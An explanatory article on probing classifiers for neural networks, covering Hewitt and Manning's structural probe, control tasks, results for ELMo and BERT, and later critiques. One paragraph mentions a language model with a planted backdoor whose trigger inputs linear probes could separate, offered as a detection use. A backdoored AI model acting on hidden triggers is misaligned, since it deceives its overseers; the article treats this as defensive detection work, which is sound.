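# Interpreting probing classifiers, from Hewitt's syntax probes to networks that play board games

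## What is a probing classifier, and what is it meant to show?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small supervised model trained to predict a known property of an input from the internal activations of a larger neural network. In the standard case, the input is a sentence, the property is each word's part of speech, and the network is a language model trained without grammatical labels. When the probe does well on new sentences, researchers have often concluded that the language model has learned about parts of speech. The method spread through natural language processing from about 2015, and since about 2018 researchers have disputed when that conclusion is justified. They disagree about both experimental technique and what "learned" means.

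### Representations, layers and frozen networks

A neural network that processes text represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and recomputes these vectors in a series of steps called layers. A word's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer. In the language models of the late 2010s, it was around a thousand numbers long. Before the first layer, the vector depends only on the word type (the dictionary entry), so "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan". The layers then mix in information from the surrounding words, so each word token (a single occurrence in a text) ends up with its own vector.

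Three such models appear often in the probing literature. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters et al., 2018) introduced ELMo, which reads a sentence with recurrent networks running in both directions and learns by predicting neighbouring words. BERT, which Google released later in 2018, is a transformer, a network whose layers let every word draw on every other word in the text, and it learns by filling in masked words. RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer on far more text. All three are now dated, so findings about them may not apply to current models.

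The layers of such a model are not interchangeable, so probing studies usually examine one at a time. *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing* (2019) reports that systems that take their word vectors from ELMo do best with a weighted sum of all its layers, with weights fitted to the task.

None of the three models learned from grammatical annotation, but there is still reason to expect some grammar inside them. John Hewitt explained why in a 2019 post for the Stanford NLP Group, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, using the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The words "the store was out of food" appear next to each other, but the chef is the one who is out of food. A model that has to predict how the story continues will do better if it connects "was" with "chef". A dependency tree records such connections by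 linking each word to the word it depends on.

### A probing experiment, step by step

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo for parts of speech in the usual four steps.

1. They started from an annotated corpus, the Penn Treebank, in which every word of the English text carries one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, plural noun or base-form verb. They trained the probe on 39,832 sentences and kept a separate set out of training.
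2. They ran the sentences through ELMo and took the vector that its first layer computed for each word. ELMo was frozen, which means that its weights kept the values they had at the end of its own training.
3. They trained the probe on pairs of vector and tag. Only the probe's weights changed, in the direction that raised the probability of the correct tag.
4. They counted how many words in the held-out sentences the probe tagged correctly. A linear probe reached 97.2%.

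Without the freezing, the third step would alter ELMo itself until it separated the tags well, and the score would describe the altered network.

Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, describes the procedure in symbols. The original model *f*, trained on a dataset Dₒ, maps an input *x* to an output *ŷ*, and its performance on this task is PERF(*f*, Dₒ). To produce *ŷ*, the model computes *f*ₗ(*x*), the representation of *x* at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a predicted property *ẑ*. Researchers train and test *g* on a second dataset Dₚ, which pairs inputs with their true labels *z*, and report its performance, PERF(*g*, *f*, Dₒ, Dₚ), usually as an accuracy.

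A figure like 97.2% depends on all four arguments in that last expression: the kind of probe, the network, the text the network learned from and the annotated corpus. The two tasks need not be related. In Belinkov's example, *f* classifies texts by sentiment while *g* predicts parts of speech.

The probe itself comes in two main kinds. A linear probe takes a representation *h* and computes

softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

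where *A* is a matrix with one row of weights for each tag and *b* holds one constant for each tag. The multiplication gives 45 scores, and softmax turns them into 45 probabilities that sum to one. For a representation of 1,000 numbers this makes 45,045 adjustable parameters. An MLP probe (short for multilayer perceptron) puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer, and leaving out the constants, it computes

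softmax(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*h*))

Here *W*₁ turns *h* into a set of intermediate values, ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, and *W*₂ computes the tag scores from the result. With 1,000 intermediate values, the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the probe has more than a million weights.

The extra layer lets an MLP probe find properties that a linear probe can't. A linear probe gives each number in *h* a fixed weight for or against a tag, whatever the other numbers are. Suppose two of the numbers are always either 0 or 1, and a property holds when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the two singles out those cases, but an MLP probe with two intermediate values can. People who prefer linear probes want to find information that is easy to get at, while others prefer MLP probes because a network may well encode useful properties in a non-linear way. The choice hardly affected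 accuracy for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, where an MLP probe scored 97.3%, a tenth of a point more than the linear one. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which use random labels, address the worry that the larger probe learns more of the task by itself.

### What the early studies wanted to learn

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies of static word vectors, which have one fixed vector for each word type. The aim was to judge these vectors in finer detail than by building them into a larger system and seeing whether it improved. From 2016, interest shifted to networks that process whole sentences.

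Machine translation prompted much of this work. Neural systems with no built-in grammar were replacing older ones that engineers had explicitly given grammar. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) asked whether the encoder, the half of the system that reads the source sentence, picks up the source language's syntax as a by-product of learning to translate. They found that it learned some kinds of syntax and missed others.

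Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, used an MLP probe on two-layer encoders to find which parts of a translation system capture the structure of words. For Arabic, French, German and Czech, tagging accuracy rose from the raw word vectors to the first layer and then fell at the second. Yet adding the second layer to the word-based Arabic–Hebrew system raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 1.11 points. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers represent word structure while higher layers concentrate on meaning. Their measurements support the claim about word structure, but the claim about meaning is a guess, because a fall in tagging accuracy shows that the tags have become harder to extract and is not direct evidence about meaning.

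*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) was also about depth, in image recognition networks. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because they can be placed at many points in a network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, a linear probe trained to name the object in a picture was wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels and 31% of the time at the last block of layers, with almost unbroken improvement in between. A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it, so the improvement must come from the form of the information. They concluded that networks distil representations that are convenient to compute with.

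A third group of studies dealt with systems that compress a whole sentence into a single vector. Developers had compared these vectors by how useful they were for tasks such as sentiment classification, which revealed little about what the vectors contained. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested whether classifiers could predict more basic properties from the vectors: how long the sentence is, whether it contains a given word, and which of two words comes first. They assumed that if they could not train a classifier to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode it, or at least not in a useful way.

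Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, extended the approach to ten tasks, with 100,000 training sentences for each. The tasks included predicting a sentence's length, the depth of its grammatical tree and the tense of its main verb. They also tried to block shortcuts. In the tense task, for example, no main-verb form occurred in both the training and the test sentences, so memorising those verbs could not help. Even so, a simple classifier that looked only at which words a sentence contains scored 77.7%, compared with 50% for guessing, because the other verbs in a sentence usually share the tense of the main one.

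Belinkov and colleagues took a probe's good score to indicate the quality of the representations, while Conneau and colleagues took it to mean that the encoder stores "readable" information. Belinkov notes in a review that researchers often used such terms without defining them precisely.

### Observational and constructive evidence

Hewitt's post for the Stanford NLP Group distinguishes two ways of investigating what a network has learned. An observational study tests the network on the task it was trained for, using inputs that bring out a particular behaviour. For example, one can give a language model the beginning "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". If it does, it has made the verb agree with "keys" despite the singular noun in between. Because such a test measures the model's behaviour directly, it needs no hypothesis about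 how the model achieves it, but it also leaves the inside of the model unexamined.

A constructive study begins with a hypothesis about how a network encodes some property. The researcher chooses a family of functions by which the network might encode it, such as all MLPs with one hidden layer, then uses labelled data to select the function that recovers the property best, which is called the probe. If the probe works, the researcher has evidence for the hypothesis and a tool that extracts the property from the network.

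Hewitt acknowledges that a constructive study answers only what he calls a proxy question, "does my model encode X phenomenon in a manner extractable by my probe?", and does not settle whether the model has learned the phenomenon. He wrote this while presenting his own structural probe, which looks for whole dependency trees in the distances between word vectors. Because the question is about "my probe", the answer depends on the chosen family of functions, and a different family can give a different answer about the same vectors.

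### Decodable, computed, used

Much of the later argument turns on three claims that the word "learned" runs together.

The weakest claim a probe can support is that a property is *decodable*, meaning that a stated kind of probe can predict it from the representation. Accuracy on held-out data that is clearly better than guessing establishes this directly. The kind of probe is part of the claim because an MLP probe may be able to predict a property that a linear probe cannot.

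A stronger claim is that the network *computed* the property, meaning that it learned in training to put the property into a form the probe can read. Adi and colleagues' results show that a probe can decode a property even when the network did not compute it in this sense. Alongside trained encoders, they tested a representation that simply averages the vectors of the words in a sentence. Averaging does not record the number of words, yet their classifier predicted sentence length, sorted into eight bins, with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common bin. Adi and colleagues attribute this mainly to a statistical side effect. The numbers in word vectors scatter around zero, so averaging more vectors gives a result closer to zero, and the classifier can use the size of the averaged vector to predict the number of words.

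Alain and Bengio found something similar in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training, its layers already cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. The probe can also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang point out that a flexible enough probe can do this for any task if the representation preserves everything in the input and there are enough labelled examples.

The third claim is that the network *uses* the property. For this to be true, changing how the representation encodes the property must change the network's output accordingly. If a network uses grammatical number, for example, altering the vectors to encode "keys" as singular should switch its output from "are" to "is". An ordinary probing experiment involves no such intervention. In Belinkov's notation, the probe *g* learns to predict *z* from *f*ₗ(*x*), and the network's output *ŷ* plays no part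 in this. A layer may carry information that no later layer uses. Belinkov observes that early work largely assumed that networks use the properties probes find, and that some researchers thought linear probes in particular would reveal the features a network relies on.

A network could use a property without having computed it, as a network that takes averaged word vectors as its input might do with sentence length. It could also use a property in a non-linear form that every linear probe misses.

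In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks. They treat high probe accuracy as evidence that a property can be decoded from a network, but not that the network uses it. They recommend probes for generating hypotheses that interventions can then test, and for auditing and detection, where it can be enough that the information is present. They give the example of a language model with a planted backdoor, in which simple linear probes almost perfectly separated the inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour from harmless ones.

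## Do word vectors contain whole syntax trees?

A part-of-speech probe labels each word separately, so its accuracy is little evidence of how the words of a sentence fit together. Conneau and colleagues had probed for the depth of a sentence's tree, but not for the tree itself. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested for the whole tree. They looked for a single linear transformation, used for every sentence, that makes the distances between a sentence's word vectors match the distances between the words in its dependency tree. They called this test a structural probe and reported that ELMo and BERT passed it but simpler baselines did not.

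### Trees as distances

The tree distance between two words is the number of edges (links) on the path that joins them. Hewitt's post for the Stanford NLP Group applies this to a variant of the chef sentence, "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In one version of its tree, "was" is at the top, and "chef" and "out" depend on it. "Ran" depends on "chef", "who" and "to" depend on "ran", and "store" depends on "to". Each "the" depends on its noun, "of" depends on "out", and "food" depends on "of". The tree has 11 words and ten edges.

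"Chef" and "was" are one edge apart, although five words stand between them. "Store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence but four edges apart, because the path runs from "store" through "to", "ran" and "chef" to "was".

Anyone who has all these distances can rebuild the tree, except for the direction of the edges, by linking every pair of words at distance 1. So if a network placed its word vectors at exactly these distances, it would have stored the tree. The full vectors are unlikely to match, because they also have to encode much besides syntax. The probe therefore multiplies them by a matrix *B*, which can stretch some directions of the space and discard others. For two words with representations *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, the predicted tree distance is

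‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

To compute the squared distance, the probe subtracts one word vector from the other, multiplies the result by the matrix *B*, squares each number and adds up the squares. *B* has one column for each number in a word vector (1,024 for ELMo and BERT-large, 768 for BERT-base). Its number of rows sets the dimension of the transformed space.

Hewitt and Manning fitted *B* to sentences with known trees by minimising

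Σₗ (1/|*s*ₗ|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | *d*(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

Here *l* runs over the training sentences, |*s*ₗ| is the number of words in sentence *l*, and *d*(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) is the true tree distance. The inner sum adds up the errors for all pairs of words in a sentence. Dividing by the square of the sentence's length turns the sum into an average, so that long sentences do not dominate the training. The vertical bars mark the absolute value. The formula in the Stanford NLP Group post omits them, but without them the loss has no minimum, because ever larger numbers in *B* would push the predicted distances further above the true ones and the sum would fall without limit.

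To get a tree for a new sentence, one computes the predicted distance between every pair of words and takes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The predicted distances need not be exact. The spanning tree will be correct if every pair of words linked in the correct tree has a smaller predicted distance than every unlinked pair.

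Because a distance has no direction, the recovered tree links "chef" and "was" without showing which depends on the other. A separate depth probe supplies the direction, since the deeper of two linked words is the dependent. A word's depth is the number of edges between it and the top of the tree. The depth probe has its own matrix, trained so that the squared length ‖*Bh*ᵢ‖² matches the depth of word *i*. In the example, "was" should come out near 0, "chef" near 1 and "store" near 4.

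Hewitt and Manning could have used a simpler design that predicts, for each word, which other word it depends on, but they saw two advantages in predicting distances. The claim is stronger, since every pair of words has to be the right distance apart, not only the linked pairs. Distances are also less sensitive to disputed annotation choices, such as whether the preposition or the noun should head a phrase like "to the store", because these choices leave the overall shape of the tree roughly the same.

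### Why the distance has to be squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it gave better results, but they left open why it did. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometrical reason.

Ordinary straight-line distances between words can match the distances in a syntax tree only if the tree is a simple chain. In the example tree, "the", "ran" and "was" are each one edge from "chef" and two edges from one another. For straight-line distances to match, "the", "chef" and "ran" must lie on a straight line with "chef" in the middle, and so must "the", "chef" and "was". But only one point lies opposite "the" at distance 1 from "chef", so "ran" and "was" end up in the same place, at distance 0 instead of 2. The same problem arises for every word with three or more neighbours, however many dimensions the space has.

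Squared distances solve this problem. Suppose "chef" is at the origin of a three-dimensional space, "the" is at (1, 0, 0), "ran" is at (0, 1, 0) and "was" is at (0, 0, 1). Each of the other three words is at squared distance 1 from "chef". By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any two of those three is 1 + 1 = 2, which matches their distance in the tree.

The same construction works for any tree. Each edge gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and each word sits one unit from its parent in the direction of the edge that joins them. A path of *m* edges then consists of *m* perpendicular steps of length 1, so the squared distance between its ends is *m*. The path from "store" to "was" has four edges, so the squared distance is 4. A sentence of *n* words needs *n* − 1 directions, which is ten for the chef sentence. Coenen and colleagues also proved that no power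 lower than the square works for all trees, because lower powers fail when a word has enough neighbours. Higher powers do work, but they knew of no simple description of the resulting arrangement.

In a space with many dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost perpendicular, so adding a random vector of about unit length to the parent's position gives nearly the right distances. A network could plausibly arrive at such an arrangement even if nothing sets the perpendicular directions in advance, but this is not evidence that BERT builds its vectors this way.

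Coenen and colleagues compared the ideal arrangement with the actual vectors from layer 16 of BERT-large, transformed by Hewitt and Manning's matrix *B*. Every edge in the ideal arrangement has a squared length of 1, but the average in BERT ranged from about 1.2 to about 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. They suggested that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks. Fitting *B* might also produce such differences, since the loss trades off errors across all pairs of words.

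*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) found a deviation that is harder to attribute to fitting. It measured the probe's distance between the subject and the verb of an embedded clause in 13 language models. Compared with a baseline, the distance was smaller when the clause had a finite verb and larger when it had an infinitive. This ordering held in all 13 models, even when the main verb was the same. Chomsky's Minimalist Program, a rival theory of grammar, predicts this pattern, but dependency trees do not.

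### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank. Their main score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of edges in the true tree that also appear in the recovered one. It ignores each edge's direction and grammatical label. Their second score is a rank correlation. For each word, it compares the order of the other words by predicted distance with their order by true distance, and a value of 1 means the two orders agree completely. They averaged it over sentences of 5 to 50 words.

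Hewitt and Manning chose baselines with features that are useful for training a parser (a program that computes a sentence's tree) but that should not contain trees themselves. The simplest, Linear, uses no vectors and links each word to the next one. ELMo0 is ELMo's context-free word vectors, which depend only on a word's spelling. Decay0 replaces each of these vectors with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sentence, where the weight halves with each word of distance from the original word. Proj0 passes the ELMo0 vectors through a recurrent network of the same kind and size as ELMo's, but with random weights. This network can mix information between words just as ELMo can, but it hasn't been trained to do so.

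| Representation | UUAS | Correct root | Distance correlation | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48.9 | 2.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| ELMo0 | 26.8 | 54.3% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Decay0 | 51.7 | 54.3% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Proj0 (untrained) | 59.8 | 64.4% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
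| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1% | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The low score for ELMo0 shows that the probe cannot learn to parse from context-free vectors. Proj0 is a more informative comparison. The probe already scores 59.8 on this untrained network's vectors, and ELMo's training adds another 17.2 points. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from Proj0 were mostly chains of neighbouring words with a few simple departures, while the trees from ELMo and BERT had much of the real structure.

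The depth results need to be interpreted more cautiously. The depth probe picked the correct root in more than half of the sentences from context-free vectors (ELMo0) alone, presumably because some words, such as finite verbs, are often roots. The probe's accuracy therefore partly reflects information about the word itself, and only the gain over ELMo0 reflects the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Manning also varied the number of rows in *B*, which limits its rank (the number of independent directions it keeps). Accuracy stopped rising at a rank of 64 or 128 in all three models, so a small part of the space was enough. With 64 rows and 1,024 columns, *B* has 65,536 parameters, compared with more than a million for the full square matrix. An exact arrangement of a 50-word sentence takes 49 perpendicular directions, so it fits in 64 dimensions.

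Hewitt and Manning's results support the claim that one fixed linear transformation reveals most of the tree in most sentences, and considerably more of it than word order or an untrained network does. Their abstract concludes that "entire syntax trees are embedded" in the geometry of these models. That is too strong for individual sentences, because at a UUAS of 82.5, a 20-word sentence has about three wrong edges on average. Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a deep network used as a probe would almost certainly parse better, but they restricted the probe because they wanted to test a strict hypothesis about the shape of the space.

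### The same matrix with a parser's loss

This restriction involves two choices: a linear transformation, and training on distances. The second has nothing to do with keeping the probe simple. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, therefore kept the matrix *B* and the distance formula but replaced the loss with one from a standard type of parser, the structured perceptron. For each training sentence, this loss is

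(total predicted distance along the edges of the true tree) − (total predicted distance along the edges of the minimum spanning tree)

If the two trees are the same, the loss is zero. Otherwise it is positive, because no tree can have a smaller total than the minimum spanning tree. Training shortens the true edges that the spanning tree missed and lengthens the false ones it included. The loss does not constrain the other distances. In the chef sentence, the predicted distance between "store" and "was" could be 4 or 40, as long as it is not short enough to bring a false edge into the tree.

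Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran both versions on the last layer of multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. They used treebanks for nine languages: Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, by 11.1 points in English. On distance correlation the result was the reverse, with the structural probe ahead in all nine. (They used a different layer and different treebanks from Hewitt and Manning, so the absolute scores of the two studies are not comparable.)

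Each version did better on the measure closest to its own training. The parser can get a perfect UUAS by making linked words "near" and all other pairs "far", but such distances do not order the far pairs, which lowers the correlation. The structural probe uses much of its capacity to order distant pairs correctly, so it can miss some of the short links that make up the tree.

To check this explanation, Hall Maudslay and colleagues replaced the parser's raw distances with the number of edges between words in the trees it had recovered, and did the same for the structural probe. The difference in correlation almost vanished, averaging 0.0006 in the parser's favour. The parser's trees were better, but that need not give it a clearer lead, because a single wrong edge can change many distances at once. If the link between "chef" and "was" is wrong, for example, so is nearly every distance between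 the part of the sentence containing "chef" and the rest.

One reviewer objected that the parser's training builds in the notion of a tree, so its success cannot show that the vectors already contained trees. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into tables of distances. The reply is sound as far as supervision goes. They tentatively recommended UUAS because researchers already understand it well, and argued that anyone who proposes a new measure should have to justify it.

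UUAS is the right measure of whether a linear transformation can extract dependency links from BERT, and the parser's results show that the structural probe underestimates how many links can be extracted. A low UUAS from a structural probe is therefore weak evidence that the links are missing. The correlation is a more direct test of whether distances in the space mirror distances in the tree, and a parser that separates only near from far does not show that they do.

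### A non-linear version

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, questioned the choice of a linear transformation. They saw no reason why BERT should store syntax in a form that suits linear probes. Replacing *B* with a neural network would have added many parameters and made the comparison unfair, so they used kernels instead, functions that measure distance as if the vectors had first gone through a non-linear transformation. The number of trained parameters stays the same. Their most successful version, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, gives the squared distance

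2 − 2 exp(−‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. For words that are close together this grows with the original distance, and for words far apart it levels off at 2.

White and colleagues tested the probe on multilingual BERT in six languages. UUAS rose in all six, for example from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. The distance correlation fell in English, Finnish and Korean and rose in the other three. They attributed this mixed result to the fact that the probe's distances cannot exceed 2. Tree distances go well beyond 2, so the probe cannot match them for distant words and mainly fits those between close words. Two other kernels did not consistently improve on the linear probe.

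White and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly. The RBF formula always increases when ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² increases, so it leaves the order of the distances unchanged. The minimum spanning tree and the rank correlation depend only on that order. Putting the matrix *B* that the RBF version learned into the ordinary linear probe therefore gives the same trees and the same scores. The kernel changed which *B* the training found, but a linear transformation could already extract the same information. This fits the parser experiment, in which a loss that concentrates on close words, without any kernel, raised UUAS in English by more than twice as much as the kernel did.

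White and colleagues also pointed out that the RBF formula resembles attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word in a transformer draws on every other. Both apply an exponential function to a measure of similarity between two transformed vectors. The researchers speculated that BERT might therefore hold syntax in a form that its own attention can readily use, but the formulas match only under extra assumptions about the lengths of the vectors. Coenen and colleagues had found more direct signs of syntax in attention. Given only the attention weights between two words, from all layers of BERT-base, a linear classifier could tell with 85.8% accuracy whether a dependency linked them, compared with 50% for guessing.

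### Other languages and other inputs

If *B* captures structure already present in the network, it might also work on languages it wasn't trained on. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) tested this with 11 languages, first training a separate probe for each. The average UUAS was 76.8, compared with 47.9 for linking neighbouring words and 52.9 for a copy of multilingual BERT with random weights in its attention layers. As in English BERT, the seventh and eighth layers gave the best results, and a rank of 64 to 128 was enough.

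Then they trained a probe on ten of the languages and tested it on the eleventh. Average UUAS dropped only to 70.4, which kept about 70% of the gain over the better baseline. This is hard to explain if the probe had only learned facts about particular words, since it had seen no annotated sentences in the test language. Transfer was much weaker for Chinese, where UUAS fell from 66.3 to 51.3, only 7.1 points above the baseline.

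French allowed a more specific test because it puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages that almost always put the adjective first, such as German and English, recovered French adjectives before the noun with an average accuracy of 84% and those after it with 86%. A probe that relied on the familiar word order would have done worse on adjectives after the noun.

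Chi and colleagues also subtracted the transformed vector of each dependent from that of its head and plotted the results. The points formed clusters that largely matched grammatical labels such as "subject" and "adjectival modifier", even though the probe's matrix was fitted only to distances and received no such labels. English and French examples of the same relation fell together.

*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) applies the method beyond written text, to networks trained only on recordings of speech. Most dependencies link words that are close together, so a chain linking each word to the next can look like a correct tree. The study therefore compared the recovered trees with both the true trees and such chains. After enough training, the recovered trees were closer to the true trees. In a network trained on sounds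 other than speech, they were closer to the chains.

*H-Probes* (2026) applies distance and depth probes to the steps of a language model's reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the best probes for a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters reached correlations of 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Both were higher than the results for shuffled data, but much lower than the same probes' results on artificial tasks built around trees.

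### How the tree takes shape across layers

Hewitt and Manning's results show how much of the tree is decodable at each layer, but not which parts appear first. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) divides the tree into a macro structure, which links the main verb to its direct dependents, and micro structures, which link the words inside the smaller phrases. In "The concert caused a major stir", the link between "concert" and "caused" is in the macro structure, and the link between "The" and "concert" is in a micro structure.

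For each layer *l*, they trained a structural probe on a weighted average of all layers up to *l*, and calculated UUAS separately for each part of the tree. They then summarised where the improvement happened as an expected layer:

E[*l*] = Σ *l* · (S(*l*) − S(*l* − 1)) / Σ (S(*l*) − S(*l* − 1))

Here S(*l*) is the UUAS of a probe that uses the layers up to *l*. If the score for one kind of phrase rose by 20 points at layer 2, by 10 at layer 5 and nowhere else, its expected layer would be (20 × 2 + 10 × 5) / 30 = 3.

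In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the micro structures had lower expected layers than the macro structure. Someya and colleagues concluded that BERT works from the bottom up, starting with phrases and then connecting them to the main verb. In GPT-2, which reads from left to right, the two kinds of structure had similar expected layers. These findings cover only single-clause sentences, and the "true" trees came from an automatic parser, not human annotators. Links inside a phrase are also usually shorter than links to the main verb, so the order might partly reflect link length. Someya and colleagues also compared expected layers between sentences on which BERT got subject–verb agreement right and wrong, but this comparison is only suggestive because BERT-base made just 16 errors and BERT-large 17, each on 1,000 sentences.

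### Larger models and distant words

ELMo and BERT are small by current standards. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues trained structural probes on BERT-large and on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two seven-billion-parameter language models from 2023. They also trained a polar probe, which extends the structural probe by using the angle between two words to represent the type and direction of their relation. Both kinds of probe still recovered dependencies far better than a word-order baseline or distances between the untransformed vectors.

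An average over a whole corpus doesn't show where the errors are, so they generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary one factor at a time. Adding adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", reduced accuracy sharply. When the subject and verb were three positions apart, the share of sentences with the correct subject–verb link had fallen by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for words deep in the tree, and at a depth of ten the probes did no better than the untransformed vectors. The predictability of the words made little difference, although earlier tests had shown that structural probes do not generalize well to nonsense words.

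A single prepositional phrase was enough to cause errors in the polar probe, which tended to attach the verb in sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse". Hewitt had been more optimistic in his post for the Stanford NLP Group. He showed four sentences with more and more nouns between subject and verb, in which BERT-large kept the subject and verb close together, though the recovered trees contained other mistakes. He offered them as an illustration and left a systematic study to others. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that BERT-large was somewhat less prone than the newer models to linking the verb to the intervening noun, perhaps because it uses the words that follow as well as those before.

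Most dependencies are short, so a probe can get a high UUAS while missing many of the long ones, which are the best evidence of syntax as opposed to word order. One remedy is to report a separate score for each grammatical relation, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) does for 42 of them.

Diego-Simón and colleagues offered several explanations for the errors. Links between adjacent words dominate the training data and may bias *B* towards them. The models may encode syntax in a non-linear form that *B* distorts, or they may not represent these structures accurately. The probe's accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities. To test the first directly, they proposed future work that would train the probe on sentences with more long and deeply nested dependencies.

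## Has the probe learned the task by itself?

The MLP probe that tags parts of speech on ELMo has more than a million weights and trains on about 950,000 tagged words. A good score might therefore reflect what the probe learned from the tags rather than what ELMo learned from text. In principle, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole sentence. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about his work with Percy Liang, Hewitt compares this to training a neural network to name the objects in a camera's pictures. We wouldn't conclude that the camera had learned to recognise objects.

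Hewitt's toy example shows how a probe can mislead even if it learns only part of the task itself. Suppose a language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network's representations separate Q from the other two but do not separate R from S. A probe given only this information would confuse R with S, correctly revealing the gap. But real representations usually also encode the word's identity. The probe can then memorise from the tagged examples which words are R and which are S, so it scores highly even though the network does not distinguish the two categories.

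Comparing the trained network with an untrained one only partly solves this problem. The comparison shows what the probe could have scored before the network learned anything from context, but does not directly measure how much the probe can memorise.

### Random labels for word types

Hewitt and Liang measured this by giving the probe a second task, which the network cannot have learned because its answers are random. They called it a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of the 45 labels at random for each word type and gave that label to every occurrence of the word. Their illustration uses two short sentences:

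| Sentence 1 | The | cat | ran | quickly | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | determiner | singular noun | past-tense verb | adverb | end punctuation |
| Control label | 10 | 37 | 10 | 15 | 3 |

| Sentence 2 | The | dog | ran | after | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | determiner | singular noun | past-tense verb | preposition | end punctuation |
| Control label | 10 | 15 | 10 | 42 | 42 |

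"Cat" and "dog" are both nouns but have different control labels, while "the" and "ran" share label 10 by chance. Grammatical information therefore does not help predict the labels. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and use the label it memorized for that word.

Because "ran" has label 10 in every sentence, what the probe memorises in training also works on new sentences. If every word token had its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on held-out text, and the task would not distinguish probes that memorise well from those that memorise badly. The probe can only guess the labels of words that never occur in training, so its highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that do occur there, plus the correct guesses among the rest. Hewitt and Liang drew the random labels with the same frequencies as the real tags.

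They built another control task for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe predicts the position of the word that each word depends on. (It makes each prediction separately, so the predictions need not form a tree.) In the control task, each word type is assigned one of three behaviours with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. A fixed position would not work as a label because a nine-word sentence, for example, has no position 12. One of their examples is "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing on the bill next Tuesday." In the correct tree, "Committee" depends on "hold" and "bill" depends on "on". In the control task, "Committee" attaches to itself, "Means" attaches to "The" at the start, and "bill" attaches to the full stop at the end.

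After training the same kind of probe on both tasks, one can compute its selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on the linguistic task but poorly at memorising arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang argued that such a probe's accuracy is better evidence about the representation.

### How much the probes could memorise

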